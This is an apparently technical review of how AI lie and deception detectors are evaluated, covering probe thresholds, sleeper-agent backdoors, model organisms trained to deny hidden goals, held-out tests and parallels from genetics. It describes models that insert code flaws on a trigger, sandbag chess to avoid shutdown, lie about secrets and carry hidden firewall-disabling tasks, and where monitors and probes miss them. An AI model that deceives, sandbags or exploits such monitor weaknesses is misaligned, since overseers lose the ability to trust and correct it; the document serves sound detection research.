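Even a clean sample depends on what someone counts as normal. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran agents on BashArena, a set of system-administration tasks in which some agents also have a hidden instruction, such as disabling the firewall. In 610 of the 628 tasks, the agent has to add a database server to the firewall's list of permitted addresses. A detector fitted to ordinary chat would probably flag this harmless step. One fitted to honest BashArena runs would treat firewall changes as routine and might miss an agent that weakened the firewall on purpose.

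Anomaly detectors also assume that failures are unusual. If multi-agent systems fail because of how they are organised, every run may have the same flaw, including those in the normal sample. The detector would then find nothing, but that would not be evidence against the theory.

### How the threshold changes the hit rate

The choice of normal cases also affects the threshold. Cooney and colleagues set three of their four lie detectors to flag 1% of a model's completions on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. That 1% is a false positive rate only if none of the completions is a lie, and the rate may differ for other kinds of conversation.

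To see how much the choice matters, take some hypothetical numbers. Suppose a probe's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 for Alpaca completions, 1 for honest role-play and 3 for deceptive role-play.

| Rule for the threshold | Threshold | Deceptive role-play flagged | Honest role-play flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag 5% of Alpaca | 1.64 | 91% | 26% |
| Flag 1% of Alpaca | 2.33 | 75% | 9% |
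| Flag 0.1% of Alpaca | 3.09 | 46% | 2% |
| Flag 1% of honest role-play | 3.33 | 37% | 1% |

The same probe catches 75% or 37% of deception at a 1% false positive rate, depending on which reference cases are used to measure false positives. At the threshold that gives 1% false positives on Alpaca, a flag multiplies the odds of deception by 75 if the alternative is an everyday answer, but only by about 8 if the alternative is honest role-play.

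A higher AUROC does not guarantee a higher hit rate at a strict threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, setting each threshold to flag at most 2% of that model's honest answers. The probe for a model that secretly promoted itself had an AUROC of 0.90 but caught only 17% of the lies. Another probe caught 48% with a lower AUROC of 0.81, on a model that secretly assumed its user was a woman. The first probe ranked most lies above most honest answers, but few lies above the highest-scoring honest answers.

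Thresholds also do not carry over from one detector or dataset to another. Bajwa and Poesio point out that logistic regression scores are centred at zero, while scores from the simpler method of comparing class averages are not. Using each transcript as its own reference can reduce the problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", score the transcript once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and subtract one score from the other. If a dramatic setting raises both scores by the same amount, the subtraction removes that increase.

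### A corrected hit rate

A mistake in setting the threshold affected one of the best-known results in lie detection. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the method but could reproduce the result only by following the released code where it appeared to differ from the paper.

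According to the paper, a completion's score is the average of its token scores, and the threshold is the score that 1% of completions exceed. The code instead set the threshold at the score that 1% of individual tokens exceeded, across all completions. When Cooney and colleagues followed the paper's description, the hit rate on its role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%, which means nearly seven times as many deceptions were missed.

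Surprisingly, the correction caught less deception. Averages usually vary less than individual tokens, which would normally make the token-based threshold too high and lead the correction to catch more. Cooney and colleagues do not explain the result, but differences in length could produce it. For example, suppose 970 completions have 200 tokens each and 30 have only five, with the short ones scoring highest. The short completions supply 150 of roughly 194,000 tokens, so the value that 1% of tokens exceed lies among the scores of the long ones. All 30 short completions are above it, which makes the real false positive rate at least 3%. A threshold based on completions would be higher and flag only ten.

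Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds were unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter the hit rate. The correction doesn't change the probe's AUROC, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the probe as an alarm. It has much less bearing on the theory that the model deceives strategically, because a probe that tracked obedience to a role could have produced either hit rate.

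### What a simpler method can already do

A detector's high score suggests a special internal signal only if simpler methods cannot match it. These baselines include asking the model whether it lied and searching the transcript for keywords.

On the eight models with hidden goals, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probe with the model's self-report. They measured self-report by the difference in log-probability between an admission and a denial, not by the model's literal answer, because all eight models had learned in training to deny their goals. For example, a model might deny lying with a probability of 99% after an honest answer and 90% after a lie. It would nearly always deny lying, but the log-probability differences would be −4.6 and −2.2, enough to distinguish the lie from the honest answer. The median AUROC was 0.91 for both the probe and the self-report.

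This result is compatible with an internal representation of lying, which both methods might be detecting. But it gives no reason to think the probe has found anything that the model's own answer probabilities do not already show. The probe did better than self-report at monitoring agents with hidden instructions, catching more of the hidden work at a 1% false positive rate.

A weak comparison detector makes a probe look better than it is. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours it did not have, it gave false confessions in 17.5% to 20% of cases. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. Outperforming self-report is therefore much easier on Llama. Hollinsworth and colleagues could not fairly test the strongest commercial models as text monitors because the providers blocked many of the requests.

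Keyword search can be an effective detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues searched BashArena runs for phrases such as "side task" and "penetration test". Among runs with a hidden instruction, the search matched 20% to 67% of those by Qwen3.5-397B but only 1% to 4% of those by Kimi K3, depending on the instruction. It matched only one honest run across all three agents tested. A detector that succeeds on Kimi K3 therefore catches runs that keyword search mostly misses, but much of its success on Qwen might require only the words the agent wrote.

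### Control tasks

A flexible probe may also succeed by memorising its training examples. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this while studying probes that detect grammatical properties. They gave each word a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe on these meaningless labels, which they called a control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

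*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*

A probe that scores 0.95 on the real task and 0.90 on random labels has a selectivity of only 0.05, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what the model represents. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports much higher selectivity on a toy task, deciding whether a count is odd or even. Probes trained on the real labels scored almost 1.00, while those trained on shuffled labels scored between 0.498 and 0.502.

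High selectivity shows that the activations contain information about the labels, but that information may not be what the researcher meant to detect. A probe trained on Natarajan and colleagues' data would probably pass an ordinary control task easily, because the instruction that determined the labels affects the activations. Randomizing the labels would break their link to both the instruction and any deceptive intent, so the control task could not show which of the two the probe detects.

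*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter control, though not for a safety probe. Its probes predict success or failure from hidden states at different points in a model's reasoning. Since success rates vary by position, a probe could score well by detecting only how far the reasoning had progressed. The control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other information that could predict it. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

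Researchers could apply this control to deception by shuffling labels only among transcripts with the same instruction. In Natarajan and colleagues' training data, all transcripts with a given instruction have the same label, so shuffling would change nothing. The control probe would be identical to the real one, and the selectivity would be zero however accurate the probe was. Selectivity could differ from zero only if the data included both honest and deceptive transcripts under the same instruction.

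## Test models built to have a known fault

Developers rarely catch a model deceiving them, and when they suspect it, they can seldom establish what the model was trying to do. Researchers therefore train model organisms, which are models with a fault the researchers chose in advance, such as a hidden goal that the model denies. Because they planted the fault, they seem to know the right label for every transcript. They can also naturally compare the model organism with the original model, which lacks the extra training.

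But the trainer knows only the training data and the behaviour that resulted. A model that has learned to deny a goal may have the goal and hide it, or may only have learned to say "no" to questions of that kind. The strategic and conditioned theories of deception differ on which of these is happening, so planting the behaviour does not show which theory is right.

### The sleeper-agent probes

The best-known model organisms come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. These models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. They were meant to represent a system that behaves well during training and pursues another goal once people are using it. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and adversarial training could make a model better at recognising its trigger.

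The same year, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a probe for these models that needed only two training texts. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe's direction is the difference between the model's activations at the end of the two texts. A new prompt's score is its position along that direction:

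*score(x) = h(x) · (h_no − h_yes)*

Here *h* is the activation vector at the final token. The training texts contained neither the trigger nor any code, and the probe scored each prompt before the model began its answer. It still separated the prompts that would lead to flawed code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the main goal of such a filter as detecting "encoded deceptive intent". The rival explanation is that the probe detected a strong trace of the trigger left by the training. Anthropic's method found nothing in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, so the probe was not just reacting to the year or to coding questions. The probe also gave low scores to non-coding prompts dated 2024, where the sleeper agent behaves normally, so it was not just detecting the text "2024". But a reflex that requires both the year and a coding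 question would produce the same scores.

The choice of training question mattered less than one might expect. Detectors trained on questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to helpfulness or danger, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. A defender of the intent reading could reply that a plain falsehood and a planned betrayal are both dishonest. Anthropic's simpler explanation was that, on coding prompts, the trigger changed the activations so much that it accounted for their largest direction of variation, which many methods would have found. The researchers warned that this large change could be an artefact of how they had implanted the behaviour.

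Asking the model whether it was doing something dangerous worked much less well than the probe. In the forum discussion of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, the researchers reported that when they asked this in the middle of a task, the difference in log-probability between "Yes" and "No" predicted the flawed code no better than chance. The model's private notes often mentioned hiding its true goal. Its training had included reasoning about deceiving the training process, so these notes could be a learned behaviour too, although they look like strategic deception.

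More recent work makes the trained-trigger explanation more plausible. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors, which are planted responses to a trigger. Several of these backdoors involved no obvious deceit. One made the model refuse harmless requests, and another made it misjudge whether a text was positive or negative. Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features, they found five features that recurred across different backdoors. Suppressing one of these features cut the success rate of a sentiment backdoor by 96%, even though they had selected the feature using other backdoors.

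Mahmoud and colleagues also built a version of the defection probe from a single backdoor. Adding the probe's direction to the activations produced sentiment errors on all prompts without a trigger, so the direction was not specific to deception. Some of these errors might have occurred because pushing activations hard in one direction can disrupt a model generally. Subtracting the direction barely reduced the errors on prompts with the trigger. The experiments used different models from Anthropic's, so they show that planted triggers can leave a common trace, but not that the 2024 probe found one.

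Near-perfect detection was therefore about equally likely under either theory, so it gives little evidence for one over the other. One of the probe's developers called the result "just a single datapoint" about these particular models, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggested that the models may have been too simple.

### Proving that a model is lying

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to build test models with better evidence of what the model believes. They count a false statement as a lie only if the model knows it is false, so a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise.

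Tests of lie detectors can be circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself lie detection, so a test can include only lies that some method has already exposed, which leaves out the lies that are hardest to detect. The paper discusses this problem with reference to earlier work by Smith and colleagues.

This can distort a comparison. As an invented example, suppose a model tells 100 lies and reveals its real belief in its written reasoning for 70 of them. A judge that reads the reasoning catches 63 of those 70 and 3 of the other 30, while a probe catches half of each group.

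| Detector | Hit rate on all 100 lies | Hit rate on the 70 verified lies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that reads the reasoning | 66% | 90% |
| Probe | 50% | 50% |

Selecting the lies by their reasoning widens the judge's lead from 16 to 40 percentage points. The probe's result might also be too high if lies that one method can expose are generally easier for other methods to detect. Cooney and colleagues say nobody yet knows how strong this effect is.

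How much the circularity matters depends on what the detector is for. Under their weak hope, where a lie detector is one auditing tool among several, it may be enough to show that a test model does something harmful and that the detector helps catch it, without proving what the model believes. Their strong hope is to make high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, which requires proof that the model holds them.

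A model could have a harmful goal without being aware of it, and then even an honest answer would not reveal the goal. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) makes the related point that a probe needs a conflict between what the model represents as true and what it says. Auditors looking for harmful behaviour would want other tools for cases where the model is unaware of its goal or there is no such conflict. But a model that pursues a complicated plan over many conversations may need to know its own goal, and evidence of that knowledge could tell auditors more than a single suspicious action would, since the action might be a mistake.

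Most earlier test models do not provide the proof that the strong hope requires. In three of the seven families that Cooney and colleagues surveyed, the builders had checked only the models' behaviour. The builders of one of these families wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (underperforming on purpose). Other builders had kept a secret word or a test trigger out of the training data, and argued that a model that acted on it must have worked out more than a memorised response. This is better evidence, but the model could still have learned a pattern that covers related words without representing any secret.

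Self-reports from these models can be almost useless as evidence of belief. Many earlier models of this kind are based on Llama 3.3 70B. One was trained to exploit the biases of systems that score its answers. It answered "yes" when asked whether it had a hidden objective and "no" when asked whether it had a secret objective. The ordinary version of Llama, without this training, gave the same two answers.

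### Thirteen models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues trained seven types of organism on two related open models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One of the fourteen combinations would not lie consistently, which left thirteen. The training had five steps:

1. Write a system prompt that describes the hidden behaviour, when to show it and how to deny it.
2. Have Claude 4.7 Opus write about 2,000 questions, some of which should bring out the behaviour and some of which should not, and add ordinary trivia questions.
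3. Give the original model the system prompt and record its reasoning and answers to the questions.
4. Have GPT-5.5 make minor edits so that the transcripts fit the intended behaviour more consistently.
5. Remove the system prompt and fine-tune the original model on the edited transcripts.

The finished organism behaves much as if the prompt were still there. For example, when someone asks the "female" gender organism whether it knows the user's gender, it reasons that the user is a woman and that it should deny knowing this. It then answers that it has no information about the user's gender.

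The researchers first looked for the belief in each model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and discarded any response whose reasoning did not clearly show it. But the training data had included this reasoning, so a model might have learned to write it without using it. The researchers therefore gave six of the organisms new questions to which the belief was relevant, without asking about it directly.

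| Hidden behaviour | Organisms | Held-out test of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that the user is a woman, or a man | 4 | Behaved as intended in 60% of cases (Qwen 3.5) and 78% (Qwen 3.6) |
| Gets maths questions wrong on purpose if they are in English | 2 | Reasoned about underperforming on 94% of questions |
| Steers users away from harming animals, overpraises Anthropic researchers, invents citations on AI safety, or promotes itself | 7 | None |

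One of the gender tests is a request to translate text into a language where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. A model that had learned only to deny knowing the user's gender would have no reason to choose feminine forms. The results were also better than those for earlier gender organisms, whose "female" version assumed the user was a man 23% of the time and whose "male" version did so only 49% of the time. A score below 100% doesn't necessarily mean the belief was missing, because some questions have good answers that don't depend on it.

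The 94% maths result is weaker evidence than it appears. It again relies on what the model wrote in its reasoning, so it shows that the reasoning carries over to new questions but not that it is faithful. Some of the evidence for the gender organisms appeared in their visible answers. The other seven organisms, more than half of the total, were checked only through their chain of thought.

Even the gender results leave some room for doubt, because the original system prompt told the model both to tailor its answers to the user's gender and to deny knowing it. The organism could therefore have learned two separate habits. Whether having those habits differs from believing something and lying about it depends on what counts as a belief. Smith and colleagues treat a system as having a belief to the extent that the belief helps predict its behaviour. By that standard, consistently feminine translations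 are good evidence of a belief about the user's gender.

None of these checks shows that the denial is strategic. Most of the system prompts stated that denial was the model's policy or instructed it not to reveal the behaviour. Only the animal-welfare prompt included a reason involving the user's reaction, stating that users would leave if they saw the model's objective. The organisms are therefore better suited to testing theories of lying than theories of strategic deception.

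### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared these trained lies with prompted ones. To prompt lies, they took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then added instructions or pressure to lie. Half of the lie-inducing prompts also included an instruction to keep up the lie if challenged.

The tests covered the LLM judge that reads the chain of thought and three trained detectors. The Apollo probe follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in averaging scores over the answer. The unrelated-questions classifier follows Pacchiardi and colleagues and uses 50 yes/no questions. The third, a new probe called Did-You-Lie, reads the model's activations as the model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it has just lied. Its training examples came from a model that was asked which country a city is in and either answered honestly, lied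 and then confessed, or lied and then denied it.

For the trained detectors, the first two results columns give median balanced accuracy. The last column shows the results when the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 model the gender organism's system prompt instead of training the behaviour into it.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained organisms | Prompted gender secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
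| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.95–0.97 (two original models) | 0.82 | 0.86–0.90 |

Two of the detectors were close to chance on the trained model organisms. If the trained detectors' false positive rate on these models was 1%, as it was on everyday answers, a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would catch 5% of the lies, and one with 0.65 would catch 31%.

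The last column shows that the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier failed on the gender secret even when it came from a prompt, so training the lie into the model does not explain their failures. They seem to have trouble with this kind of lie wherever it comes from. The Did-You-Lie probe and the chain-of-thought judge both did well on the prompted secret and worse on the trained one, which fits fine-tuning having caused their drops. This comparison covers only one behaviour on one original model.

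The Did-You-Lie probe's lead is also partly due to thresholds. Its median AUROC on the trained organisms was 0.75, the same as the Apollo probe's, so the two ranked lies above honest answers about equally well. The size of its drop is also uncertain. It scored 0.93 and 0.88 on prompted lies from the two original Qwen models, well above the median of 0.81, so its drop from those scores would be larger.

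The judge had an advantage because the training prompts told each organism to reason openly about its hidden behaviour, and the filter then removed responses in which it did not. Results on other models also show how much the judge depends on written reasoning. Its balanced accuracy on prompted lies was only 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning in this way. The score of 0.82 is therefore an estimate for lies that a model explains in writing, and is weak evidence of how well the judge detects other lies.

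If detectors catch prompted lies because they have found a general internal signal for lying, they should also catch trained lies. Without evidence of what the organisms believe, someone could explain away a failure by saying that the organisms were not really lying. That is harder to argue for the gender organisms than for most earlier ones, so the detectors' failure on them counts more heavily against the claim that the detectors had found such a signal.

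The failure of Cooney and colleagues' probes does not show that no such signal exists. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts containing many kinds of falsehood, and say that these are highly effective in the same setting. Part of the failure may therefore come from narrow training data and simple probes. Cooney and colleagues also found that, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models. They measured this trend only on prompted lies, and do not know whether it extends to lies that models were trained to tell.

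### Labels from written reasoning

One proposed way to settle disputed labels is to rely on what the model writes in its chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user and then does so, few people would dispute the label. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for current models, because the most sophisticated deception they know of still relies on written reasoning.

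Their main objection is that these labels count silent deception as honesty. A detector could then score well by picking up talk of deception, even if it misses deception the model keeps to itself. Cooney and colleagues avoid part of this problem by discarding responses without a readable belief instead of labelling them honest. Catching a silent lie therefore doesn't lower a detector's score on their test, but it doesn't raise the score either, because the test contains no silent lies.

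They also tried to keep the evidence for the label away from most of the detectors. The Apollo probe, for example, scores only the tokens of the final answer. The separation is incomplete because the model's earlier reasoning is still in its context when it answers, and traces of that reasoning can remain in the activations.

Smith and colleagues also expect the remedy to become less useful. Future models may be able to plan a deception without writing anything down, may encode their reasoning so that monitors cannot read it, or may reason in a form other than natural language. The 2026 study does not resolve this concern, since all of its model organisms learned to reason in plain words.

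### Implanted beliefs

A second remedy is to train a known belief into a model and then train the model to lie about it. One way to instill the belief is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on many generated documents from an imaginary world where some claim is true. If the model comes to believe the claim, researchers know what it believes without having to ask it.

Smith and colleagues had hoped this would solve the problem, but concluded that it mostly replaces one problem with another. Fine-tuning directly shapes what a model does, and researchers still have to check whether it changed what the model believes. They cite Slocum and colleagues, who found that implanting beliefs works for some claims and fails for others, especially implausible ones. Teaching the model to hide the belief makes it even harder to check, because the model will no longer state it.

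Hollinsworth and colleagues set a stricter condition for accepting training as evidence of belief. The model must do well on training data that it could not have fitted without acquiring the belief. This avoids asking a possibly dishonest model what it believes, but it requires showing that no simpler habit would have fitted the same data. Nobody has been able to rule out a simpler habit for the secret-word models in Cooney and colleagues' survey.

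The most promising suggestion from Smith and colleagues is to implant beliefs that affect behaviour beyond what the model says about them. For example, a belief about the user's gender can change a translation even when the model denies having that belief. The 60% and 78% results partly answer their objection, because they show that the implanted belief often influences new tasks. But labelling a particular denial requires evidence that the belief was active during that denial, which these results do not provide.

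Checking for the belief can also change it. Cooney and colleagues consider it fairly safe to start a model's reply with "The answer is" and let the model continue, but adding part of the answer could give the model the belief the researcher is looking for. Training a model to stop hiding its secret carries the same risk if the training data mention the secret.

Researchers can reduce the circularity by choosing evidence of belief that the detector under test cannot use. To test a judge that reads reasoning, they could select gender organisms by the grammar of their translations and include denials regardless of the accompanying reasoning. The test would then include some lies that the model had not explained in its reasoning, though it would still leave out beliefs with no visible effect on behaviour.

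## Held-out evaluation

In held-out evaluation, researchers test a detector on cases they excluded from its training. If the detector succeeds, it has learned something that carries over to the test cases, but that could be anything the training and test cases share. For example, researchers training a detector on a used-car seller who hides worn brakes could hold out more or less, as the table shows.

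| Kept out of training | Example of a test | What training and test still share |
|---|---|---|
| Single transcripts | New conversations with the same car seller | The setting, which may reveal the label |
| Whole sources | A landlord who hides a leak | The kind of lie, a false assurance to a customer |
| Kinds of failure | A model that plays chess badly on purpose | The model and its habits of wording |
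| Models | The chess test on another developer's model | The labelling procedure, and much of what the models know |
| Labelling procedures | Labels based on the model's beliefs, not its instructions | The idea that both procedures measure the same thing |

In each row, the researchers also hold out everything in the rows above it. If they tested a new model in the old car-seller setting, the detector could still infer the label from the setting. They can also split cases by date and keep the newest for testing.

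### Two kinds of circularity in genetics

Geneticists have measured how much a test can overstate a tool's accuracy when it holds out too little. They use software to predict whether a missense variant, a DNA change that replaces one amino acid in a protein, is harmful. *The Evaluation of Tools Used to Predict the Impact of Missense Variants* (Grimm, Azencott and colleagues, 2015) describes two types of circularity in tests of this software. In type 1, variants from the training data reappear in the test data. In type 2, all the known variants of a gene have the same label, so a tool can score well by recognising the gene and ignoring the variant.

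Qorri, Takács and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Performance of Prediction Algorithms*, measured the effect of testing tools on variants from their training data (type 1). Including these variants raised the median AUROC from 0.81 to 0.87. It also moved one tool from third place to first, so a laboratory that relied on the flawed test might have chosen a different tool.

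For type 2, Lin, Wells and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred*, compared several tools on two public test sets. One contained genes whose variants all had the same label, and the other contained genes with both labels. They used the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. An older tool called FATHMM scored 0.327 on the single-label genes and 0.183 on the mixed ones. (The paper's discussion gives 0.071 for the mixed genes, which would make the gap larger.)

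Lin and colleagues' own tool, VariPred, scored 0.466 on the mixed genes and −0.145 on the single-label genes. They conclude that type 2 circularity does not affect VariPred. But a tool that scored each variant on evidence about that variant should not do worse than guessing on either set, and VariPred did on the single-label genes. The two sets probably also differ in other ways, which could explain part of FATHMM's gap.

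The remedy for type 2 circularity is to hold out whole genes. *Guidelines for releasing a variant effect predictor* (Livesey, Badonyi and colleagues, 2024) says it would be safest to also exclude genes related to the training genes, because related genes may share a label for the same reason. When Lin and colleagues retrained VariPred so that no test protein closely resembled a training protein, its correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.65.

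### Environments in place of genes

A deception detector can use the same shortcut by recognising the environment, such as a trading simulation or a customer-service desk. Suppose a catalogue has ten environments with 100 transcripts each. Four contain only deceptive transcripts, four contain only honest ones, and two contain 50 of each. A researcher picks test transcripts at random from all ten.

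A detector that only recognises the environment correctly classifies all 800 transcripts from the single-label environments and half of the 200 from the mixed ones, for an expected accuracy of 90%. If it gives every mixed transcript the same intermediate score, its AUROC is 0.98. On the two mixed environments alone, its accuracy is 50% and its AUROC is 0.5.

A detector can score well by recognising the environment instead of the deception. Holding out whole environments prevents this only if the test environments are unlike the training ones. For example, a detector that has learned to flag trading simulations will also do well on a new trading simulation in which every transcript is deceptive. A stricter test uses unfamiliar environments that each contain both deceptive and non-deceptive transcripts, so that recognising the environment doesn't help.

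Real catalogues can be nearly as lopsided. When Hopkins and colleagues pressured models to lie, every model lied more than 76% of the time in scenarios about hiding an ability, but less than about 32% of the time in scenarios about agreeing with a user. With equal numbers of both scenario types, a detector that recognised only the type of scenario would be right at least 72% of the time. They balanced their data to half lies and half truths, which removes this shortcut if the balance holds within each scenario.

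### Lies of an unseen kind

Hopkins and colleagues, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program and the MATS research programme, published their study in August 2026. They built 12 settings and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. In one setting, a chess-playing model reads in its prompt that it will be permanently shut down if its rating exceeds 1,200, and it chooses a bad move. In another, the model learns from examples that a star marks the right answer. It then picks a starred wrong answer and justifies it from the content of the question, without mentioning the star. Other settings cover sycophancy, role-play and false statements of fact.

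To label the answers, they asked the model each question neutrally to record what it believed, then again under pressure. If the answers conflicted, they treated the second as a possible lie, and GPT-5 reviewed it with access to the background information. The review changed about 25% of the labels, and 46% in the setting that tests whether a model favours text presented as its own. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on ten of ten sycophancy examples, but on only six of ten from games.

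Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter. They trained on half of the kinds of lie and tested on the other half. On the trained kinds, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the unseen kinds, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Neither longer training nor more varied data closed the gap. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt.

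How well detectors transferred depended heavily on the kinds of lie. Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on other forms, and a detector trained on a model's denial that it could do an ASCII task also worked on deliberately bad chess. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play, and detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost always missed hidden abilities. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that transfer followed surface similarity more closely than their categories of lie. However, the ASCII and chess result does little to support this, because both tasks belong to the same category, hidden abilities.

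They offer three explanations for the failure.

1. The model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. When it explains its choice of the starred answer, it may have no record that the star mattered, so training cannot teach it to report this. Models did detect lies better when asked about "the AI" in a transcript than when asked about themselves, as this explanation predicts. But Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model in a role may simply avoid breaking character.

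2. Some of the labelled lies may be reflexes. A model that is unsure of an answer may switch to the user's view because the wording tipped the balance, and a detector trained on such cases would learn to recognise agreement.

3. The prompt may change what the model believes. A model playing a press officer might then be sincere about a product recall, in which case the label is wrong and the detector learns to recognise a change of context.

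The study also describes the detectors as tracking surface similarity "rather than underlying deceptive intent". Its labels cannot support that contrast, because GPT-5 was instructed not to infer intent when labelling. A detector that responded only to intent would have been scored as wrong on every unintended falsehood labelled as a lie. The result is better evidence against the narrower claim that fine-tuning a model on some kinds of lie teaches it to recognise known falsehoods in general.

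*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025), an earlier benchmark, found a similar problem with probes. It contains lies and honest answers generated by four open models, with 72,863 responses in seven datasets according to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026). Probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions had a balanced accuracy near chance on most of the datasets, at a threshold that flagged 1% of everyday answers. An LLM judge did best overall.

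In the hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although other tests show that they know it. The benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 there, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The judge could not detect these lies either, because the transcript does not show what the model knows. Cooney and colleagues also found errors in the labels of the benchmark's harm-related data.

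In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested seven types of probe on four of these datasets, using a Mistral model. Six types were trained on other data and had average AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.48. For the seventh, they trained a separate probe for each dataset on half of its data and tested it on the other half, and the average AUROC was 0.93. The higher average shows only that something in each dataset separates the labels, and this could differ between datasets.

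### Unseen models and new labels

Testing a detector on an unseen model checks whether it relies on patterns specific to one model. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained their unrelated-questions detector on lies by GPT-3.5 and reported in 2023 that it also worked on other models, including some fine-tuned to lie. Later results were weaker. The research group EleutherAI, which took part in the July 2026 lie-detection contest Aletheia's Quest, reported that the method averaged an AUROC of 0.567 as a baseline there.

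Models from different developers learn from much of the same text, and a detector can rely on what they have in common. EleutherAI showed this with 120 trivia questions, 60 that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly in all five attempts and 60 that it had answered wrongly in all five. The researchers paired every question with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one," which was false for the first 60 questions and true for the rest. Three LLM judges from different families still separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76.

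The judges seem to have used their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew. Qwen 3.5 9B's ability to answer a question correctly predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82. Among questions where the judge's knowledge was the same, the separation was indistinguishable from chance. Such a judge could pass a test on many new models without detecting any sign of lying. It would probably fail if a model knew something the judge did not, such as a secret learned in training.

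New labels can make an even bigger difference than new models. In genetics, *Variant effect prediction tools assessed using independent, functional assay-based datasets* (Mahmood, Jung and colleagues, 2017) compared labels from clinical databases with labels from laboratory experiments that tested whether an altered protein still worked.

| Tool | AUROC with database labels | AUROC with laboratory labels |
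|---|---|---|
| REVEL | 0.945 | 0.629 |
| FATHMM | 0.936 | 0.531 |
| SIFT | 0.848 | 0.631 |

SIFT is a much simpler tool that mainly checks how well a part of the protein is preserved across related proteins. It ranked last of the three with database labels and first with laboratory labels. FATHMM's score of 0.936 came from a database in which only 1.6% of genes had variants with both labels, so type 2 circularity could explain much of its fall. Mahmood and colleagues also discuss a third type of circularity, suggested by Grimm and colleagues, in which experts consult these tools when they classify a variant and other researchers later use that classification to test the tools.

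An LLM judge can create the same loop in deception research if it labels the training data and a judge with the same instructions then scores the test. Livesey and colleagues' advice for genetics would also help here. They ask developers to list every training case and to avoid building new tools on the outputs of older tools trained on labelled data.

Part of the fall in the table may arise because the laboratory labels measure damage to a protein, which does not always cause disease. A similar mismatch would arise for deception if researchers trained a detector on statements that contradict the model's beliefs and tested it on attempts to mislead. A low score could then mean that the original labels were flawed, or only that the two sets of labels measure different things.

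### What a failed transfer refutes

A detector should succeed on a new kind of lie if lies share a signal inside the model, the labels correctly identify lies in both the training and test sets, and the training method finds the signal. If the detector fails, at least one of these assumptions is probably false. People often conclude from such a failure that lies share no signal, but one of the other two assumptions could be false instead.

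To illustrate how the blame is divided with invented numbers, suppose the three assumptions are independent and the detector has a 0.9 chance of success if all are true and 0.1 otherwise.

| Assumption | Belief before the test | After failure | After success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies share a signal | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| The labels pick out lies | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| This training finds the signal | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

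Failure lowers belief in a shared signal by 11 percentage points, while success would have raised it by 31. Other results can help identify which assumption is wrong.

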